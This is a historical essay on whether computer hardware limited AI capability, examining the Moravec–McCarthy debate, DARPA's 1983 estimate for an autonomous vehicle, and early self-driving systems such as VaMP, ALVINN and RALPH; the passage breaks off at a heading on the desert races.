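# When has enough hardware been the binding constraint on AI capability?

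## What it means for hardware to be the limit

Since the 1950s, researchers have argued over how far computer hardware limits what artificial intelligence (AI) programs can do. Some predicted that machines would drive cars or beat chess champions once processors became fast enough. Others held that processors were already fast enough and that nobody had yet written the right software. Both groups were reasoning about compute, the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. A compute-based argument is a claim that a capability is near, far off or already possible because of how much compute it needs.

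In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled an early round of the dispute. In the early 1970s he was working at Stanford on stereoscopic vision, in which a computer judges distance from two views of a scene. He found the laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at roughly one MIPS (a million instructions per second), "hugely insufficient" for doing even this in real time. It was also short of memory. John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence. He believed the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

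McCarthy's own writing mostly supports this. In the 1955 *Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and three colleagues called "our inability to write programs" a bigger obstacle than machine capacity. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

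Moravec and McCarthy argued the point directly in May 1976. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million. He compared AI to early aviation, where flight is nearly impossible with too weak an engine, however good the theory, but a strong engine lets people get bad aeroplanes into the air and learn from them. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that current ideas would produce human-level vision even on machines a billion times more powerful. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power", which is much softer than the view Moravec later remembered.

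McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own estimates, by which a PDP-10 could fully process a million-pixel picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. If a brute-force method for vision existed and lacked only speed, someone could run it slowly and show that it worked. This seems to answer the claim that a finished method needed only a faster machine. It is weaker against Moravec's other claim, that researchers need speed to find the method, because at 44 hours a picture, trying one idea on a hundred pictures takes six months.

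### Four inputs

McCarthy had applied the same view to driving in *Computer Controlled Cars*, a 1969 essay with notes added in 1995. It proposed an "automatic chauffeur" that would see the road through television cameras. McCarthy thought a computer about as powerful as the PDP-10 would do, once engineers had made it small enough to fit in a car. (In the 1995 note he said only that "maybe" it could have been done, but that machines 200 times faster had become cheap.) He called the programming "the pacing item", with visual recognition its most intricate part. Testing would come next, and he estimated that showing the car to be five times safer than a human driver would take about 25,000 car-years.

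McCarthy's essay includes three of the four inputs that matter in arguments of this kind. Hardware means processors, memory and sensors. Algorithms are the methods a program follows, including any it uses to learn. Validation means gathering enough evidence that a system is safe or good enough to use. The missing input is data, the recorded examples a program learns from. McCarthy expected programmers to write the driving rules themselves, so the essay doesn't estimate how many examples a car would need.

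An input is the binding constraint on a capability if more of it, with the others held fixed, would have brought the capability sooner. Development economists use the same idea to decide which reform a country should try first. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) discusses Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, where the average worker in 2010 had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. If a lack of schooling had been the main thing holding employers back, they should have been bidding wages up, but workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling and experience. A low level of an input is weak evidence that it binds, so slow computers are weak evidence that hardware was the limit. Santos and Hani add that an input binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs that complement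 it.

### Neural networks and the hardware they use

Most of the AI systems that now interpret images, translate or write are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. Whatever the network has learned about how pedestrians look is stored in its weights rather than written by a programmer.

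Training sets a network's weights. The network processes an example, software compares its answer with the correct one, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each weight to shrink the error. Each change is small, and, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, the accuracy comes from repeating the step over thousands or even trillions of examples. Inference means running the finished network, with its weights fixed. Developers train a network once, usually in a data centre and often over weeks, but they need compute for inference every time the network runs. In a car, the onboard computer has to supply that compute within a fraction of a second. Hardware can therefore be ample for training and far too weak for inference, or the reverse.

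Researchers have found that the error of many networks falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The formula fitted to this curve is called a scaling law. A common form is error = floor + A/C^b, where C is compute and A, b and the floor are estimated from measurements. If b is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor. Similar formulas exist for the amount of data and the number of weights. A forecaster can use these formulas to estimate how much error more compute would remove, but only for the kind of network and data used in the fit.

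Processor speed can also mislead, because a processor must fetch a network's weights from memory before it can multiply by them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second, therefore sets a separate limit. Makers of car computers quote processor speed in TOPS, trillions of simple operations per second, while researchers usually count training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Suppose a computer performs 100 TOPS, reads 100 billion bytes per second, and runs a network with 10 billion weights of one byte each. The arithmetic for one pass takes about 0.2 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 100 milliseconds. Unless the computer can reuse each weight for several inputs at once, it can run only ten passes per second, and doubling its TOPS would barely increase that rate.

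### Enough for which program, and to do what?

Whether hardware is enough depends on the task and the speed required, as Stanford's robot cart shows. By 1971 a PDP-10 could steer the cart along a high-contrast white line at about 0.8 miles per hour, according to the Stanford history page *Stanford Cart*. Between 1974 and 1979 Moravec wrote a program for the same computer that did a harder task, mapping obstacles in three dimensions. *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* reports that the program needed about 10 minutes of computing for each metre of travel, and that the cart lost track of its position about every 20 metres.

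Driving with the later program required faster hardware, but faster hardware alone would have been far from enough. A machine roughly 8,000 times faster would have brought the program up to 50 kilometres per hour, but at that speed the vehicle would have been lost after about a second and a half.

The required hardware also depends on the level of performance. In a 1998 article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec matched vision tasks to processor speeds: 1 MIPS for tracking a white line, 100 MIPS for following a road, and 1,000 MIPS for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. These figures assume the methods of the time, and they fall as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms for image recognition were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed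 accuracy falls to a sixteenth in three years.

This also partly explains why McCarthy and Moravec could disagree for so long. McCarthy claimed that some program, not yet written, would run well enough on a PDP-10. Failing to find that program does not refute the claim. Moravec was mostly talking about programs that people knew how to write, or could hope to find by experiment. If McCarthy was right, the 1970s were a hardware overhang, a period in which the hardware for a capability exists but the software does not. Chess had an overhang, but usually nobody can confirm one until someone writes the software.

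### Four tests

The most direct test is to run modern software on an old computer. If the software works, the old hardware was sufficient for inference, and something else was missing. The reverse test is to run old software on a modern computer. If the capability appears, the old software had been limited by hardware.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did both with programs that solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula built from true-or-false variables, and the program must find values that make the formula true or establish that none exist. The benchmark had 200 puzzles, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. These are the scores of the best program in each combination:

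| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

New software alone added 33 puzzles and new hardware alone added 20. Together they added 122, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The benefit of newer hardware varied by program. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the score of the oldest program, Grasp, from 73 to 76, while another old program, siege, went from 37 to 93. The program that did best on the new computer solved 77 puzzles on the old one, where a rival solved 106. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, but warn that the result might differ for other puzzles. They also did not use competition sets whose largest puzzles would not have run on the old machine, which probably understates the benefit of the new hardware.

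The experiment on old hardware has a further weakness for neural networks. A trained network may run on an old computer even though no computer of that period could have trained it. Success would then show that there was enough compute for inference, but leave open whether there was enough for training.

Historians can't rerun the past, but they can look for moments when one input jumped and the others did not. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried something close to this in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, comparing the dates of a set of AI advances with those of their key algorithms and datasets. On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the advance, and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that data may have been the limit, but computers also became far faster during those 18 years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of data from that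 of hardware. People may also build a dataset because they can see that a problem is becoming solvable.

The remaining test takes forecasts of how much hardware would be enough for a capability and measures the lag, which is the number of years between that hardware becoming available and the capability arriving. The lag is negative if the capability came first. McCarthy's claim about cars has a lag of about half a century, since the PDP-10 was on sale in the 1960s and driverless cars began carrying the public around 2020. A long lag shows that the stated hardware was not sufficient given everything else available at the time, but it does not show that the hardware would ever have been enough. The driverless cars, for instance, carried computers more than a million times faster than a PDP-10.

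A missed date is less informative when the forecast included no hardware figure. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1973, McCarthy wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody understood intelligence well enough to schedule its development. Clearly something had been missing, but we can't determine what it was from the missed date alone.

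### When two inputs run short together

All four tests are easiest to interpret when only one input is scarce, but often several are. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) treat computing as one factor in a production function, an economist's formula in which inputs multiply each other and each has diminishing returns when it grows alone. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, they found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. The returns diminished steeply; for example, ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. The percentages measure how closely hardware and performance moved together, but they are weaker evidence of how performance would have changed if hardware had grown and the algorithms had stayed the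 same.

Suppose a car's detector misses (5/H + 5/D)% of pedestrians, where H is its hardware and D is its training data, each measured as a multiple of what the developer has today. H and D are both 1 today, so the detector misses 10% of pedestrians. The developer needs to reduce that to 2%.

Ten times the hardware reduces the misses to 5.5%, and unlimited hardware reduces them only to 5%. More data alone has the same limit. Ten times as much of both reduces the misses to 1%, well within the target. Neither input is therefore the binding constraint under the definition above, because increasing one while holding the other fixed cannot deliver the capability. Yet both are holding it back. If the developer could accept 6%, ten times as much of either would be enough, and it would be odd to call one of them the bottleneck.

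If the data grows tenfold in 2005 and the hardware in 2012, the detector reaches its target in 2012, and observers will say that hardware was the bottleneck. They are right about the years from 2005 to 2012. If the dates were swapped, they would say the bottleneck was data, because observers tend to name whichever input arrived last. In 2004 the detector needed both, so either answer would have misled anyone asking for "the" bottleneck. They might have spent the whole budget on faster computers and ended up stuck at 5%.

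In the argument of 1976, McCarthy may have been right that the ideas of the day would not produce human-level vision even with a million times more computing, and Moravec may also have been right that no idea within reach would have produced it on a PDP-10.

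## DARPA's 1983 estimate for a self-driving vehicle

In 1983, seven years after Moravec and McCarthy's exchange, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) estimated how much hardware a self-driving vehicle would need. The estimate appears in *Strategic Computing*, its plan for a research programme on which it expected to spend about $600 million over five years.

DARPA had a reconnaissance vehicle in mind. It would cross up to 50 kilometres of country at speeds of up to 60 km/h, choose its route from a digital map, and revise the route when its sensors found something in the way. A vision system would find roads, obstacles and landmarks. An expert system, a program that applies a large set of if-then rules taken from human experts, would plan the route and issue steering and speed commands. These were the estimates:

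| | Available in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: computing speed | 30–40 MIPS | 10–100 BIPS | 250 to 3,300 times |
| Navigation: rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 | 70 to 140 times |
| Navigation: number of rules | 2,000 | 6,500 | about 3 times |

Vision accounted for nearly all of the computing. Applying one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions, so applying 7,000 rules a second would take perhaps a few hundred MIPS, a few per cent of even the lower figure for vision.

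The computers also had to fit in the vehicle. DARPA allowed them 6 to 15 cubic feet (roughly the inside of a refrigerator), a weight of 200 to 500 pounds, and less than a kilowatt of power, including cooling. It estimated that existing machines exceeded these limits by factors of 10 to 10,000.

DARPA could not wait for ordinary processors to improve, because it expected them to get at most 20 to 30% faster each year. Even at 30%, processors starting at 40 MIPS would not have reached 10 BIPS until 2004, or 100 BIPS until 2013. The agency therefore planned to build parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. It wanted one that could perform a billion operations per second on sensor data by 1986, and a trillion by the end of the decade.

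### Scaling up from the laboratory

DARPA based the vision estimate on laboratory programs, scaling up their computing needs to match the speed of the vehicle. One example was a university robot that found its way along corridors and needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. DARPA noted that the robot would need about a thousand times more computing power to move at walking pace.

At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so by the same calculation the robot's program would have to run 15,000 times faster. If the laboratory computer ran at about 1 MIPS, as university machines of the time often did, the vehicle would need about 15 BIPS, which is within DARPA's range.

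A later experiment implies a similar requirement. *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array* (Clune, Crisman and colleagues, 1987) describes moving a stereo vision program called FIDO onto Warp, a DARPA-funded parallel computer that could perform 100 million floating-point operations per second. FIDO's ancestor had taken 15 minutes per step. On Warp, a step took less than five seconds, and the robot moved continuously at about 100 millimetres per second. A vehicle at 60 km/h moves about 170 times as fast, so by simple scaling it would need about 17 billion operations per second.

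The arithmetic therefore seems sound, at least to within a factor of ten. But the estimate covers only the computing power needed to run 1983 methods at 60 km/h. Running the same program on a faster computer would not correct its mistakes, such as confusing a shadow with a ditch.

DARPA's plan included new vision software as well as new machines, because existing programs could recognise objects only in "highly specific task domains". DARPA was treating 10 to 100 billion instructions per second (BIPS) as necessary for the vehicle, but not sufficient.

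The exact figures probably don't deserve much weight either. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's long-range goals for vision would take a trillion operations per second, 10 to 100 times the other estimate. It called this a millionfold improvement on affordable machines. But it put those machines at just under 100 million operations per second, which makes the improvement about 10,000-fold.

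### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied much of the early vision software. The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, about 3 metres wide and 4 metres long. It used far more power than the plan allowed, as it carried three racks of electronics and an air conditioner that could remove about 18 kilowatts of heat.

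The vehicle's first public test, in May 1985, was to follow one kilometre of paved road at 5 km/h. According to Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, the steering needed a correction every 40 milliseconds, but the best vision algorithms took about a thousand times that long. So the vehicle steered along a path computed from one image while the computer worked on the next.

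This works only if the vehicle does not reach the end of its path before the next one is ready. The team estimated that the vehicle's sideways error, in metres, would be 0.3 + 0.02D after D metres of travel. They allowed half a metre of error, so no path could be longer than 10 metres. An image is one processing period old when its path becomes available, and the vehicle must then use that path for another period. The vehicle therefore had to cover less than 10 metres in two periods. At 5 km/h, that allows 3.6 seconds per image, and the software took 2.4 seconds.

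At 60 km/h the same formula allows 0.3 seconds, so the vehicle would have needed a computer only about eight times faster than the one it had. That figure is surely too low, since a vehicle at 60 km/h has to see much further than 10 metres ahead to stop in time. Still, it suggests that following a clear, paved road required far less computing power than the task DARPA had based its estimate on.

The vehicle passed the test, using vision for 870 of 1,016 metres and a stored map for the rest. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports that in June 1986 it covered 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 km/h, including a near-hairpin turn. That October it steered around obstacles on the road, and reached 20 km/h where there were none. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks.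 In November it averaged 14 km/h on the road.

The vehicle was still far from its goals for 1990, which included driving 50 kilometres of paved and unpaved road at up to 50 km/h (Leighty and Lane, 1985, *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*). It never attempted this. DARPA dropped the yearly targets after a review in November 1987 and cancelled the project in April 1988.

### Shadows, sun and dirt

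The software found the road by colour. The pavement at the test site was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so the software subtracted the blue image from the red one to make pavement and dirt easier to tell apart. It then sampled pixels it predicted were road, used them to set a threshold, and marked every pixel on one side of the threshold as road.

The same software could work one day and fail the next. According to Turk and colleagues, shadows, potholes, dirt and patches of new tarmac all made the threshold unreliable. They reduced the problem by using only the brightest sampled pixels, since most of these areas were darker than clean road. Dirt was the exception, and heavy vehicles working around the test track kept bringing more of it onto the pavement. In autumn, the low sun also glinted off polished pebbles in the road surface.

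Turning the road's outline in the image into a three-dimensional path caused further trouble, and the Maryland researchers went through four algorithms:

- The "vanishing point" algorithm worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes concluded that the road had folded back under itself.
- The "flat earth" algorithm was fast, but it assumed that the ground was level.
- The "hill and dale" algorithm could handle slopes but failed on curves.
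- The "zero bank" algorithm could handle both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, and the team postponed it.

Only the last of these would have worked with faster hardware. The other three failed because they could not handle the shapes of real roads. But the last one, which could handle slopes and curves, needed more computing, so hardware may have become more of a limit as the software improved. Lowrie and colleagues expected this. They named image understanding as the most significant gap for the later demonstrations, and processors as another, because more robust algorithms would need far more computing.

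There is other evidence that hardware limited the vehicle. Leighty and Lane described the onboard image processor as "almost compute bound" at 10 km/h. It could not analyse the video and the laser range measurements together, so the software had to choose between them. This was a loss because the laser measured shape and did not depend on the colour of the road. Turk and colleagues write that they chose their video methods partly to suit the hardware.

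Moravec's argument that researchers need fast machines to find good methods is harder to apply here. At about two seconds per image, the team could try a new idea on a thousand pictures in little more than half an hour, so the computer was probably fast enough for experiments with simple methods like theirs. The yearly demonstrations may have been a bigger obstacle, because they kept the vehicle busy and encouraged the engineers to choose software that worked on one particular road.

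### Why speech recognition did better

The same programme funded speech recognition research, which was much more successful. DARPA wanted a system by 1992 that could recognise sentences from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It estimated that this would take 20 BIPS, which is within the range it gave for the vehicle's vision. Researchers largely achieved the speech goal, whereas DARPA was already scaling back its vision targets in 1987. Historians usually conclude that added computing power helped vision less than any other part of the programme, but clearly helped speech recognition.

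Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, helps to explain the difference. It used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each speech sound. Each state produces certain acoustic measurements with certain probabilities. Given the measurements A, the program searches for the sequence of words W that maximises

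P(W) × P(A | W).

The first factor is the probability of that sequence of words, and the second is the probability that someone speaking those words would produce those measurements. Sphinx estimated the acoustic probabilities from about 4,200 recorded sentences by 105 speakers, so programmers did not have to write them by hand. On a task with a 997-word vocabulary, it recognised 96% of spoken words correctly when a grammar limited which words could follow which, and 71% without one.

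A method like this can use extra computing to improve accuracy. A faster machine can follow more candidate sentences at once, so it is less likely to discard the right one early. It can also use more detailed models. The sound of a "t" depends on its neighbours, so Sphinx used separate models for the same sound in different surroundings. With 48 basic sounds, there are about 110,000 possible combinations of a sound and its two neighbours. No set of 4,200 sentences could cover them all, so Lee merged similar ones. The shortage of recordings therefore limited the models' detail before computing power did.

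The vehicle's road-following software had no comparable way to use a faster computer. A computer twice as fast would have let it apply the same colour threshold twice as often, but it would still have made the same mistakes about dirt.

Speech recognition may not have needed the hardware DARPA had planned, and vision might have been able to use it. In 1993 researchers at BBN, another DARPA contractor, recognised continuous speech with a 20,000-word vocabulary in real time on a single workstation, which probably ran at about 100 MIPS. The 1983 estimate of 20 BIPS for half that vocabulary was therefore perhaps 200 times too high, largely because researchers had found better ways to search.

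Vision got little of the computing power that DARPA had estimated it would need. Leighty and Lane expected Warp to be on the vehicle by mid-1986, but it arrived only in the summer of 1987, a few months before DARPA gave up the yearly targets. Even Warp's 100 million operations per second were about 1% of DARPA's lower estimate for vision and 0.1% of the upper one. The conclusion that more computing power did not improve vision is therefore based on increases far smaller than the one DARPA had called for.

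Early work also suggested that vision could use computing the way speech did. *The Warp machine on Navlab* (Crisman and Webb, 1991) describes two road-following programs that ran on Warp aboard Carnegie Mellon's test vehicle. One adapted conventional vision methods, and the other used a neural network that learned to follow the road during the drive.

### When the hardware arrived

Benchmark figures for ordinary desktop processors suggest that the lower end of DARPA's requirement, 10 BIPS, first fitted in a vehicle in about 2000, and the upper end, 100 BIPS, in about 2007. A Pentium III of 1999 ran at about 2 BIPS, so five small computers would have reached 10 BIPS within the plan's limits on volume, weight and power. The first four-core desktop processors, in late 2006, ran at nearly 50 BIPS each, so two or three would have reached 100 BIPS. Specialised image processors might make either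 date a few years earlier.

In 2000, research cars could keep to a motorway lane while a person supervised. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert race that DARPA had organised, and by 2007 others had driven among moving cars on closed streets. The desert race is the closest match to the vehicle of 1983, though an imperfect one, because the organisers supplied the route as a list of satellite-navigation points. The lag depends heavily on which capability one counts:

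| Capability | Lag from 10 BIPS (about 2000) | Lag from 100 BIPS (about 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | 5 years | −2 years |
| Driverless cars carrying the public, about 2020 | 20 years | 13 years |

DARPA's estimate was quite good for something like the vehicle it described. Its schedule was further off, since the agency had hoped for such machines by about 1990. The long lags in the second row don't really count against the estimate, because DARPA never claimed that 100 BIPS would be enough to carry passengers through a city, and the cars that did so had at least ten times as much computing power.

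Algorithms were probably the main limit on the Autonomous Land Vehicle between 1985 and 1988, though hardware was also short. With 10 BIPS on board, the team could have used the laser and camera together and run the slower road-following algorithm. The vehicle would have been faster and steadier, but it probably still could not have crossed 50 kilometres of unfamiliar country. Data was hardly a limit, because the software learned almost nothing from examples and could not have used more of them. Validation was not a limit either, because the vehicle drove on a test site with a person ready to stop it and was not yet good enough to need proof that it was safe.

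## Cars that followed roads on small computers, 1986 to 2007

In 1987, a German van drove itself along an empty motorway at 96 km/h, using about a dozen ordinary microprocessors, while DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was averaging 14 km/h on its test road. Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, had begun the work that led to the van in the 1970s. Dickmanns (2015) recalls in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that he started from a forecast about hardware. He expected microprocessors to become ten times faster every four to five years, and therefore about a million times faster within two to three decades, when computers small enough for a car would be able to interpret video as it arrived.

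Rather than wait for those computers, Dickmanns looked for a useful driving task that was "visually simple by definition", and chose driving on German motorways. They have no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights, and their curves follow a known formula.

### Predicting where the lane will appear

Most vision programs of the time took seconds or even minutes to analyse an image. Dickmanns's program kept a running estimate of the van's position and the shape of the road, and used each new image only to correct it. It repeated four steps every 80 milliseconds:

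1. It started from its current estimate of the van's position and heading in the lane, the road's curvature (C0), and the change in curvature per metre (C1).
2. From the van's speed and steering, it predicted where the van would be at the next image, and where the lane edges should appear in that image.
3. It read only small windows of 32 by 32 pixels around those places, and searched each window for an edge at roughly the predicted angle.
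4. It compared the edges it found with the edges it had predicted, corrected the estimate, and set the steering and speed.

On a flat road with gentle curves, the sideways distance from the van's line of travel to the centre of the lane, L metres ahead, is approximately

y(L) = y0 + aL + C0L²/2 + C1L³/6,

where y0 is that distance beside the van and a is the angle between the van and the road. Each term grows differently with distance, so the program could work out the cause of an error. If the van had drifted by 20 centimetres, the lane edges would be off by 20 centimetres at both 10 and 30 metres. If the bend was sharper than estimated, the error would be nine times larger at 30 metres than at 10.

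The size of each correction came from a Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The filter makes K large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the measurements are noisy.

The first version of the hardware could handle at most six windows, which together contained about 6,000 pixels, or roughly a tenth of a 240-by-240 image. The program also didn't need to store earlier images, because the estimate already summarized what they had shown. In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* (1997), Dickmanns estimated that using predictions to guide the image processing had made it 10 to 100 times more efficient.

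The method works only if little changes between images, so Dickmanns insisted on at least about ten images per second. At that rate a van travelling at 108 km/h moves 3 metres between images, and each piece of road appears in about eight images as the van approaches it. DARPA's vehicle needed 2.4 seconds per image in 1985. At that rate the van would have moved 72 metres between images, and the prediction would have been nearly useless.

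### From an empty motorway to traffic

The van, called VaMoRs, weighed 5 tons. In 1987 it was tested on more than 20 kilometres of new motorway that had not yet opened and lacked some lane markings. The 96 km/h was the van's top speed. *Dynamic monocular machine vision* (Dickmanns and Graefe, 1988) reports that it drove the whole stretch several times in various weather conditions.

The processors were Intel 8086s or 80286s running at 8 MHz, according to a paper on the group's method in the proceedings of the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*. Chips like these ran at between 0.5 and 1 MIPS, so the van's processors together probably had about 10 MIPS.

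As processors improved, the group moved on to traffic:

| Year | Vehicle | Processors | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | VaMoRs, a van | About 12 Intel chips | Empty motorway, up to 96 km/h |
| 1994 | VaMP, a Mercedes saloon | About 60 transputers | Three-lane traffic near Paris, up to 130 km/h |
| 1995 | VaMP | PowerPCs, each about ten times as powerful as an early transputer, alongside some transputers | Munich to Odense in Denmark, up to 180 km/h |

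Transputers were processors with direct links to their neighbours, which made it easier to divide an image among them. VaMP's transputers probably had a combined speed of several hundred MIPS. Using them, the car could follow its lane while tracking up to five vehicles ahead and five behind. It could also detect when a lane change was safe, but it made the change only after the human agreed.

Hardware was clearly a limit by this point. According to the second part of *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015), doctoral students had worked on recognising moving people and on the three-dimensional shape of moving objects, but the car's computers were too slow to run their programs in real time.

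On the 1995 trip, VaMP drove more than 1,600 kilometres automatically, about 95% of the distance over which the team tried automatic driving. Its longest uninterrupted stretch was close to 160 kilometres. A safety driver watched the road, set the desired speed, used the indicator to request lane changes, and took over when the system failed.

VaMP failed mostly at roadworks. German road crews paint temporary yellow lines over the white ones, and VaMP could not distinguish the two colours in its black-and-white images. Cars that cut in close ahead also caused trouble, because the cameras had a narrow field of view and the software took too long to settle on a distance. VaMP needed colour cameras to detect the yellow lines, so a faster processor alone would not have solved that problem, but Dickmanns also considered colour processing very demanding for the computers of 1997.

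VaMP also drove too fast to stop within the range of its cameras. At 180 km/h a car needs about 150 metres to stop even under hard braking, and the cameras covered about 100 metres. VaMP therefore needed a safety driver at that speed even when its software was working perfectly.

### ALVINN and the drive across America

Dickmanns's group wrote its model of the road by hand, but Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to steer. *ALVINN* describes a network with three inputs: a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points, and the network's own output from the previous image indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 45 steering units running from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active steering unit.

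The network had about 37,000 weights, so it needed about 37,000 multiplications per image. An ordinary Sun workstation in the university's test van, Navlab, could do these. In the first tests, the van drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Another team at the university had reached one metre per second on the same path with hand-written software, but that software ran on the much faster Warp computer.

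Pomerleau needed Warp, a large machine, only to train the early ALVINN, which could then drive on a small one. Training took half an hour, whereas the hand-written programs had taken many months of work to reach a similar standard.

Training examples were harder to get. Pomerleau trained the first network on 1,200 artificial road images, because real images would have had to cover many roads and lighting conditions, and he would have had to collect them again if the camera moved. He wanted to train it on a person's steering instead, but a good driver rarely strays from the lane, so the training data would have included few examples of recovering from a mistake.

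Later versions of ALVINN solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image to show the road as it would look if the van were out of position, then calculating the steering that would bring the van back. A few minutes of human driving could then supply enough examples for one type of road. ALVINN had been limited by a lack of data, and Pomerleau made up for much of it with a better algorithm.

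RALPH, not ALVINN, steered the car on the famous drive across the United States. Jalopnik reports that Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN and spent the first months of 1995 building RALPH to replace it. RALPH tried several possible curvatures for the road, straightened the image according to each, and kept the curvature that made lane markings, ruts and road edges line up best. It could use any feature that ran along the road, such as worn tyre tracks, so it didn't need lane markings.

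In July 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* reports that RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98%. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, so they were also responsible for avoiding collisions. VaMP controlled its speed as well as its steering, so by this measure its 95% was the greater achievement.

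The two men took the wheel on newly paved roads without markings, and sometimes because of shadows or a low sun, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Pomerleau recalled that at the time they predicted fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015.

### Was DARPA's estimate too high?

By the late 1990s there were enough working systems for Moravec to compare vision tasks by the computing they had needed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the full ladder:

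| Computer speed | Vision task | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot | Early robots |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey-scale patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long Navlab trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of space | Stereo vision programs |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

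These figures are probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. A year later Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that Navlab 5 had used a 25-MIPS laptop, a quarter of the ladder's figure for following roads. His month and starting city for the trip also differ from the university's, so he may have been writing from memory. VaMoRs had followed a motorway with about 10 MIPS.

Even 100 MIPS is only a hundredth to a thousandth of the 10 to 100 BIPS that DARPA estimated in 1983. Either DARPA's figure was far too high, or the cars of the 1990s were doing a much easier task.

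Most of the gap seems to come from the task. In open country, DARPA's vehicle would have had to judge the shape of the ground and pick out obstacles. Moravec put those tasks at 1,000 and 10,000 MIPS respectively, but his figures assume a slow robot. His mapping program processed a little over one view per second at 1,000 MIPS, which he considered adequate for slow indoor travel. A vehicle that needed ten views per second would require nearly 10,000 MIPS. The programs for finding objects in clutter used about 36 billion instructions per search, so ten searches per second would take 360,000 MIPS.

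Moravec's evidence therefore implies that DARPA's task required roughly 10 to 360 BIPS, which is no lower than DARPA's own range. Like DARPA's estimate, these calculations don't account for better methods.

Better methods probably explain the rest of the gap. If prediction reduced the computation needed for image processing by a factor of 10 to 100, a task that DARPA would have put at 10 BIPS might have needed only 100 to 1,000 MIPS. But prediction requires a good model of what the camera is about to see. Engineers design motorways to a formula that provides such a model, and nobody has an equivalent formula for rocks and gullies. DARPA's estimate was therefore much too high for following a motorway, but it may have been about right for a vehicle in open country. The agency's desert races partly tested this.

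### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

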